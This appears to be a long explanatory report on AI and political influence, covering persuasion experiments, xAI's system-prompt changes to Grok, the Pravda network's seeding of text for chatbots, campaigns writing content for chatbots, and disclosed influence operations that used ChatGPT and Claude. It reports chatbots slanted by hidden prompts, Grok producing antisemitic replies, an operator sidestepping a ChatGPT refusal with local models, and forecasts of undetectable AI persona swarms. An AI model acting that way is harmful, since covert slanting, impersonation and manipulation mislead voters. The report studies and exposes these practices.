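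Such an estimate divides the cost of getting one voter into a conversation by the share of conversations that change a vote. If a conversation costs $3 and 5 in 100 change a vote, each changed vote costs $60. A model twice as persuasive would halve that cost, so changing a vote with today's models may well cost less than the estimate. But once a lobby has texted every voter in the state, it can't buy more replies at that price, though it can always run its adverts again.

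### Whether the laboratory results carry over

Even before the Velez experiment came out, several writers had argued that persuasive chatbots were having little effect on the world. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the laboratory results are real but calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part". He thinks it is harder to get people's attention and to change views they already hold, and he expects these difficulties to limit the effects "for the foreseeable future", whether the aim is good or bad.

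Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion after looking for effects and finding none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if AI had been winning over voters late in the campaign, the polls should have overestimated the Democrats instead. Known foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also found almost no audience.

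The election argument doesn't prove much. AI-generated adverts don't hold conversations, as the chatbots in the alarming experiments did. Polls miss by four points for many reasons, and an error that large could hide an effect of a third of a point, or even two points, in either direction. The response rate for campaign chatbots is better evidence because it directly measures the bottleneck, which is getting people to reply. But it comes from one campaign and doesn't show whether the people who replied changed their minds.

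Linch (2026) agrees about the present in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch guesses that AI is, overall, more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional, such as a salesperson or a diplomat. In making this guess, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments.

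But Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include deception, building relationships, inventing ideologies and capturing attention. Linch also suspects that experiments understate what current models can do. In an OpenAI test based on r/changemyview, human raters ranked GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. The Zurich team's bots, which were free to lie about who they were, reached the 98th percentile on the live forum. Linch thinks the second test is more realistic because real manipulators will not follow ethics rules either. That is a fair point, but the two tests measured different things, and the Zurich figures leave out hundreds of deleted posts.

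The main disagreement is about attention. Simon treats it as a limit on persuasive models that better arguments would not remove. But if capturing attention is itself a persuasive skill, as in Linch's definition, models could get better at it and the limit might weaken. The Velez experiment supports Simon in that the subject rarely came up. However, its chatbot was instructed not to seek attention, and the arguments that did reach people had little effect, which a better model or a longer conversation might change.

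Repeating that experiment with each new generation of models, under the same restrained instructions, would help settle the matter. If Simon is right, the result should stay about the same, because a better model would not make people talk about basic income more often. A campaign could test the other half of the question by randomly assigning voters to hear from a chatbot, a human volunteer or nobody, and letting the chatbot choose how to start the conversation. The survey afterwards would have to cover everyone on the list, including those who did not reply. A rising response rate from one election to the next would be evidence for Linch's broader view of persuasion.

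Neither test would cover a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year. Researchers would need to recruit people who already have such a chatbot, randomly assign some to a version that starts arguing for a policy, and compare its effect with that of an unfamiliar chatbot making the same case.

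## Changing what a chatbot says: Grok and the Pravda network

Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot to test a hidden slant, but Elon Musk's company xAI has repeatedly changed the political answers of Grok, a chatbot the public already used. Grok also replies to posts on Musk's social network X, where users often ask it to settle arguments.

### "White genocide" and the promise to publish

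On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The term refers to the false claim that there is an organised campaign to kill the country's white people. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes an exchange in which a user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then turned to white genocide and the anti-apartheid chant "kill the Boer".

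xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that, in the company's words, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". IT-Online carried the statement, in which xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and a review of every change, but did not explain how an unauthorised person had got such access.

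xAI had made a similar excuse before. In February, users discovered an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not absorbed its culture, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. There is no public evidence that Musk ordered either change. But the two episodes show how few people it takes to alter what a chatbot tells everyone who uses it.

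Users noticed the May change within hours, but they would have had little reason to suspect a slant confined to questions about South Africa.

### The July update

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI rewrote the prompt again, this time openly. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new version told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased. The prompt also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

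xAI later blamed other instructions, although that line was the obvious suspect. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said a software update late on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI identified through experiments as the cause. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok therefore joined in when a thread contained hate speech. This resembled the sycophancy of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, except that it came from a few sentences in a prompt and happened in public.

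xAI had promised after the May episode that the public would be able to review its prompts. But the line about offending people does not appear anywhere in the published history, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Anyone relying on that history would have blamed the wrong instruction, or at least missed some of the right ones. Outsiders can't check xAI's account either, and an accident with old code is less embarrassing than a deliberate instruction.

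Grok 4, released days later, looked up Musk's posts when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. AFP found that it did this only for some questions, and that Grok denied having instructions to consult Musk's opinions. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt, quoted by The Decoder (2025), that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

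### Three places to put a slant

The best evidence that xAI's prompts moved Grok's politics comes from a *New York Times* analysis, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters used Grok's API, the interface for software developers, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By the 11 July prompt, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025).

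Some changes closely followed Musk's complaints. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he objected and promised to "fix" it by morning. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite theme of Musk's. Without xAI's prompt, Grok gave much more neutral answers to the 41 questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The reporters could make this comparison only because xAI had published its prompts and sold access to the model without them. If an owner does neither, outsiders can't compare a chatbot's answers with and without its prompt.

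Training data are harder to change and inspect. According to Maginative, Musk complained that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in what the model had learned before anyone gave it instructions. Elbouanani and colleagues took 52,304 Grokipedia articles that also exist in Wikipedia and trained copies of the same models further on one version or the other. The choice of encyclopedia could reverse a model's leaning. xAI and OpenAI do not publish the training data of their leading models, so outsiders can't trace a leaning in them to particular texts.

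A chatbot that searches the web can also be slanted by the sources it finds. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

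A model with a very slight preference for one party will name that party every time if it has to choose, so the 97 per cent figure does not mean that GPT is strongly partisan. OpenAI objected that the test used the API and did not reflect ChatGPT, which refused to pick a candidate. Parikh replied that simple prompts got round the refusals and produced mostly the same choices (Sizov, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*).

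The study also does not show that the search results caused the slant. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. But refusing is sensible for a model that has no information about the candidates, and a model that already leans right may search for conservative sites. To separate the effect of the search results from the model's own slant, Convovo would have to give each model the other's search results. Begeek also reports that some of the Grok requests contained extra instructions that the researchers could not see, so even the API may not show how a model behaves without its owner's guidance.

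### People who used a slanted model

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how a politically slanted chatbot affects users. The researchers recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the slant by adding hidden text to each message, and told participants about it only afterwards.

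In one task, people asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used it as a search engine, and only about 6 per cent asked for its opinion. On the two subjects that liberals usually support, the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, for both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one on these subjects, because the neutral one had already moved people towards the liberal side.

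In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot leaned against their own party.

| Service | Democrats, conservative chatbot | Republicans, liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
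| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the chatbot's direction, though only four differed significantly from the changes among people who used the neutral version. Fisher and colleagues found that the versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different things. The conservative version talked about the safety of citizens, for example, and the liberal one about a fairer society, and a fact-checker would find little to correct in either.

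The experiment measured opinions only immediately after conversations that averaged five exchanges, and it covered topics on which few people have firm views. The slant was also strong, because the researchers gave the model explicit instructions on each topic. The experiment is good evidence that people who ask a slanted chatbot for help will shift their opinions somewhat toward its slant, but it doesn't show how much Grok's July prompts changed anyone's opinions. No study appears to have measured that.

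### Whether it helps to know

Just over half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. But Fisher and colleagues had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit from recognising the bias. People who notice a bias may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued the economists' case to them over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. One version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

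| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement, on a 0–4 scale | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman and the politician | 0.86 | 28% |

The stronger warning also cut the share of people who completely abandoned their original view from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. People who had read it wrote more and argued back more.

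Even so, more than 70 per cent of the effect remained after people were explicitly warned that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning also made people less persuaded by a chatbot that was making the economists' case and had been instructed to be truthful. Politicians who accuse chatbots of bias can therefore make accurate answers less persuasive, as well as slanted ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test what happens when people believe a chatbot is on their side, as many conservatives may believe of Grok.

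### The Pravda network

Someone who does not own a chatbot can still try to change its answers by changing the text it draws on. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper Pravda. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes it as republishing material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers through sites that appear independent. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. According to UNITED24 Media, some of its sites are named after Ukrainian cities and others after Western targets, such as NATO and Emmanuel Macron.

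NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network's intended readers were machines. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33 per cent of the time. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

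Sadeghi and Blachez claimed more than this evidence supports when they wrote that the 3.6 million articles were now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems, because an article can be on the web without any chatbot using it. Some of the material does reach chatbots, though. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used the sites as sources, which could bring the sites' claims into training data under Wikipedia's more respectable name.

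### Why a second audit found much less

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025, seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. They asked each chatbot 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, four times from each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot, and only four of those used the sites to support a false claim.

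The two audits counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, so nobody can recount its answers by the stricter standard. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, including less popular ones, and the companies had seven weeks to react to its report before the second audit.

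The choice of questions probably explains less than it seems to. NewsGuard picked obscure claims, on which chatbots are most likely to fail. Alyukov and colleagues mostly did the same, since five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard and another five copied very specific stories from Pravda sites. Their sample has a different weakness, which is that its 416 answers cover only 13 subjects.

They do offer a convincing account of when chatbots cite the network. All 34 citations came in answers to the obscure questions, and none in answers to the three about widely debunked claims. They call the obscure subjects data voids, meaning that reliable sources have written little or nothing about them. A chatbot searching for a supposed biological laboratory in Armenia may find only Pravda's version.

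From this they conclude that the cause is gaps in coverage rather than "grooming", the deliberate seeding of text for chatbots to absorb. But the evidence is compatible with both. They argue that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions, but an operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects nobody else had covered. Publishing 10,000 articles a day is one way to find such subjects, whether or not anyone planned it. The audit does show that the network's reach was small. To encounter its claims, a user had to ask about something very specific and poorly covered, and even then the chatbot usually cast doubt on the claim.

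### Candidates who write for chatbots

Most candidates for minor office are data voids too. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature in 2026, found that chatbots had almost no information about his work with small businesses. When asked whom to support in the primary, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his website, and the chatbot then favoured him, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). This is weak evidence, because it compares only one answer before the change with one after, and chatbots can answer the same question differently. But a single web page could plausibly matter when there are only a few about a candidate.

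Lloyd had used CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something launched in June 2026 to show candidates how chatbots describe them. Its recommendations included updating Wikipedia and posting threads on Reddit. Jordan Haines, the group's technology chief, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told The Straits Times that the models change too unpredictably for anyone to control reliably. Both may be right, since it is easier to change a chatbot's answer once than to make the change last.

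Caucus AI, a company that tracks what chatbots say about candidates, published new material on Wikipedia and found it in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later. Volunteer editors may eventually remove a false claim, but a chatbot could repeat it to a voter before then.

Larger campaigns can buy more than a few web pages. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report, describes a strategy that the Texas firm Visigent proposed to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent offered to create hundreds of policy pages, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, produce Reddit and YouTube content, and keep changing the material until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. Such services can cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. The proposal is a sales pitch, and Reuters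 does not report that Minogue's campaign accepted it or that the method works.

It is reasonable for a candidate to want to correct the record. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found errors in more than a third of chatbots' answers about the vote, including invented candidates and made-up financial scandals. Publishing a page of answers under Lloyd's own name is ordinary campaigning, and if a chatbot cites the page, voters can see where the claim came from. But the same words in a Reddit thread look like the opinion of an uninvolved member of the public, both to the chatbot and to anyone who follows its link.

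Nobody has measured whether any of this changes votes. Estimates of the audience vary widely. Caucus AI estimates that at least 16 million voters get election information from AI, while the National Conference on Citizenship's chief executive says a quarter of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate. Any effect is probably greatest in obscure races like Lloyd's, where one campaign can supply most of what a chatbot finds.

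## Covert influence operations that used ChatGPT

Governments and hired firms have used chatbots to write under the names of people who don't exist, whereas Dustin Lloyd put his own name on the text he wrote for chatbots to find. Most of what the public knows about these operations comes from OpenAI, which bans customers it catches and publishes reports on some of them. Its 2026 reports describe busy, sometimes very large organisations that mostly failed to find readers.

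### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most of these operations on a six-step scale of how far they spread. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, designed it for investigators who find an operation while it is running. They usually can't survey its audience and often don't know what its operators want, but they can watch where its messages go, and a message has to reach people before it can change their minds. In the hypothetical examples below, the lobby with 400 fake pensioners campaigns against a tax on second homes.

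| Category | What has happened | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | The pensioners post on Facebook and mostly answer each other |
| 2 | Spread on one platform, or several platforms without spread | They also post on X and YouTube, and nobody else joins in |
| 3 | Spread to new communities on several platforms | Real homeowners share the posts on Facebook and X |
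| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | A newspaper quotes one of the pensioners |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | An opposition leader repeats the complaint in a speech |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The government drops the tax |

The number of posts doesn't determine an operation's category on Nimmo's scale. He puts a Polish operation from 2017 in Category One, although it produced 15,000 tweets within minutes, because it failed to catch on and was over in a couple of hours. The scale doesn't measure persuasion either, since a politician can repeat a planted story in a debate without convincing anyone.

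### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning secret campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to these reports, 300 people did this work in the user's province, and other provinces had similar teams. They ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and worked on more than 300 foreign platforms.

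In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included accusing her of far-right leanings, stirring up anger about American tariffs, and sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on a campaign that closely followed the plan.

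The refusal seems to have hindered the operators very little. According to the status reports, the teams ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. OpenAI found memes and posts matching the campaign on several sites, and none appeared to come from ChatGPT.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. In late November its most popular YouTube video had four views. Its posts on X typically had no likes or replies, and its most successful image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Some posts may have done better before OpenAI checked, since the operators recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days.

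The unit's poor results were not limited to the Takaichi campaign. In another update, the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments. People writing progress reports for their superiors have an incentive to make the results look good, so this is unusually convincing evidence of failure.

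The same teams may have had more success at silencing critics. They claimed to have provoked Hui Bo, a government critic on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were sent, but X had restricted his account, and a search for his name brought up impostors first. The operators also spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian. According to the status reports, some targets posted less or stopped altogether. A campaign like this can change which opinions the public hears without persuading anyone, yet it would score very low on the Breakout Scale.

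### Same prompt, very different audiences

The February report also covers a content farm (an operation that produces text in bulk) linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The farm used ChatGPT to write posts for Rybar's own accounts and short English comments that then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

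In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed was seen more than 150,000 times and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed was seen 57 times and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text.

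That reading is sensible, though it rests on one batch. Some tweets may have been better written than others, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference. The example also shows that AI is most useful to a propagandist who already has an audience and needs material for it, as Rybar did. The teams attacking Takaichi had material but no audience.

Another operation relied on the existing audiences of news sites. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote long articles about African politics that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Several African news sites published them, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's own Facebook pages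 had small audiences, with about 3,000 followers on one and almost none on three newer ones.

A similar operation in Argentina defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian accused of leading a cult. People in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay produced articles and comments in Argentine Spanish, and regional news sites published some of the articles. The operation's Facebook posts usually got fewer than ten reactions.

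### Data centres, tariffs and an invented institute

The next report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first group posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The accounts often linked to genuine news stories about power prices, so they deceived readers mainly about who was posting.

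The second group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. The operators told ChatGPT to show Donald Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X also claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says is entirely false. Most of the posts OpenAI identified drew little or no reaction.

The third disclosed operation put far more work into its disguise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with a street address in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site credited one paper on migration to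 an Australian professor of food science.

ChatGPT did not write any of that, but users in Russia had it write posts promoting the site and replies to real people on Substack, a newsletter platform. They told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. The posts got few views, although Telegram channels connected with the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell what these people knew about the Russian operators.

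| Operation | Probable origin | OpenAI's rating | Widest known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | China | None given | 108 views for one image |
| Rybar content farm | Russia | Top of Category 3 | Over 150,000 views for one tweet |
| Articles on African politics | Russia | Low Category 4 | African news sites |
| Defence of Konstantin Rudnev | Several countries | Low Category 4 | Argentine regional news sites |
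| Data centres and tariffs | China | Category 1 | Little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Low Category 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |

Rybar probably reached far more people than the articles credited to Dr Godsin, but it has a lower rating because the scale ranks an operation higher if it gets into mainstream media, however few people read the article. The categories also leave room for judgement. OpenAI puts the June activity on a single platform, but says elsewhere in the report that the data centre material appeared on several, which would make it Category Two by Nimmo's definition. The campaign against Takaichi also looks like Category Two, since it used at least four platforms and did not catch on anywhere.

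### What ChatGPT contributed

ChatGPT's most obvious contribution is volume. Operators asked it for comments in batches, and the instructions for the Argentine operation called for 20 posts a day from every fake account. Its ability to write in foreign languages may matter more. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of Chinese firms that monitor and manipulate public opinion, notes that such firms have struggled to find staff with good foreign language skills. The operators in the June report wrote their prompts in Chinese and received text in English, Italian and Japanese.

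The operations also used ChatGPT to save time on a lot of office work that their audiences never saw. They used it to edit status reports, sort usernames and links into worksheets, and help with code for logging in to several platforms automatically.

None of the six operations appears to have used ChatGPT to argue with one person at length, which is what it does best in experiments. A criminal group in the February report came closer. It ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, with an AI chatbot as the flirtatious receptionist, and found its victims through paid adverts. A political operator could copy this, but would still need voters to start talking to the chatbot, and few voters reply to campaigns that text them openly.

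### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best independent evidence on how AI changes influence operations comes from DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. On 20 September 2023 it switched from copying other sites' articles to rewriting them with an OpenAI model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the articles from before and after the switch, using a nearly complete collection gathered before the site's operators knew they had been discovered.

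After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier months and covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

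The older articles came mostly from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American site with a strong partisan slant. An early language model therefore did about as well as people who write such material for a living. The rise in output is harder to interpret, because copying and pasting is quick and AI can't have saved much writing time. The operators also had a model score stories for importance, which may have helped them choose what to publish more quickly. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed in the same weeks.

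They did not measure how many people read the site. Its best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress, which would put it in Category Five. The yacht story was one of a few carefully made inventions. The thousands of rewritten articles around it were probably there to make the site look like a newspaper. AI made those articles cheaper to produce, but the operation still depended on a story that people wanted to pass on.

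### Firms that sell influence

In 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, went public with nearly 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system called GoPro for producing and spreading propaganda. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* lists the campaigns it allegedly served, including one in 2020 that tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. The researchers say the firm was also building profiles of thousands of Americans.

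The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that GoLaxy denies any affiliation with a government agency. That denial is hard to reconcile with the firm's own publicity, in which Ohlberg found that it had openly listed security and military bodies as clients. GoLaxy's claims about its technology's capabilities deserve as much suspicion as its denial. *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) points out that such firms work to financial targets and compete for contracts. The same kind of sales pressure led Cambridge Analytica to boast about its profiles.

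According to Ohlberg, the fake accounts named in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg adds that fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing and that people continued to do much of the work.

She also describes a market that may help to explain why so many Chinese operations have no audience. Since 2016, government offices at every level in China have had to respond quickly to online criticism, and courts, hospitals and tax bureaus now buy services to do it. Within China, censors can delete criticism and paid commentators can drown out the rest, but abroad the client can generally buy only the commentators. A count of posts may also satisfy an official who needs to show that the office has responded, even if nobody in Japan has read them.

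The most automated operation disclosed so far used Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had an invented personality and political views. The service used Claude to write the accounts' comments and to decide whether each account should like, share, reply to or ignore a given post.

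The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thinks the operator preferred to promote moderate views steadily over a long period rather than try to go viral. The Breakout Scale is a poor guide to this kind of operation, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also points out. Anthropic does not report how many of those users replied or whether any changed their minds, and it does not name the clients or the accounts, so outsiders can't check whether the service achieved anything.

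### What the companies cannot see

An AI company can monitor only its own customers. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi because an operator who had other models available used ChatGPT to edit the campaign's reports. If the operator had used an open-weight model instead, OpenAI would have had nothing to investigate. Many of the other operators were careless too. DCWeekly published articles that still contained the model's notes to the site's operators, and a site in Ghana ran an article that someone had garbled by removing the dashes, apparently to hide that AI had written it.

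The disclosed cases may therefore understate what a careful operator can do. But the tally of 50,000 posts covers work done with or without any particular tool, and readers showed the same lack of interest in those posts. The tally is one unit's record, so it can't rule out a more skilful team elsewhere.

OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. Every report shows the company catching wrongdoers, and a small audience suggests that it caught them in time. The conflict is greatest in the June report, because OpenAI depends on new data centres that many Americans oppose, and it published evidence that some of the objections came from China. OpenAI acknowledges that the public debate is legitimate and that the operation exploited existing concerns. The campaign reached almost nobody, so it can't be the reason people complain about electricity prices, but a reader could still conclude that those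 complaints are foreign propaganda.

Outside checks have become rarer. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations. Outsiders can still inspect some of OpenAI's evidence, because its reports include hashtags, screenshots and website addresses. Meta also supplied the lead that exposed the articles on African politics.

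### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect much more capable operations. Their article in *Science* has 22 authors, including Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who worked on the experiments with conspiracy theories and election candidates. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms.

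Such a swarm could study a community, join it, and test many versions of a message. Because its members would write differently and post at different times, software that looks for suspiciously similar accounts might miss them. Schroeder and colleagues first warn of false consensus. They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what others around them seem to think than to evidence. If 30 apparently unconnected neighbours all turn against a tax, a voter may take that as 30 separate judgements, even though one operator produced them all.

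Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend partly on how platforms are designed and what they reward. They acknowledge that the Russian accounts of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions, but argue that human staff were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits.

No operation disclosed so far fits the whole definition. China's "cyber special operations" have the accounts and platforms but employ hundreds of people. The service that used Claude comes closest, with lasting personas and a model making the minute-by-minute decisions, although Anthropic called the service only semi-autonomous. As late as October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

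Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the sceptical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*. They write about AI and elections in general and do not reply directly to the *Science* article. They argue that attention is scarce and settled views are hard to change, the same obstacles Simon sees for persuasive chatbots. Against the idea that repetition wears people down, they cite a trial in which 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

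That trial is good evidence that producing more messages does little to persuade people, and the disclosed operations support this. It is weaker evidence that faking a consensus would also do little, because people know that an advert comes from a campaign. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when one AI secretly runs most of the accounts in someone's online community.

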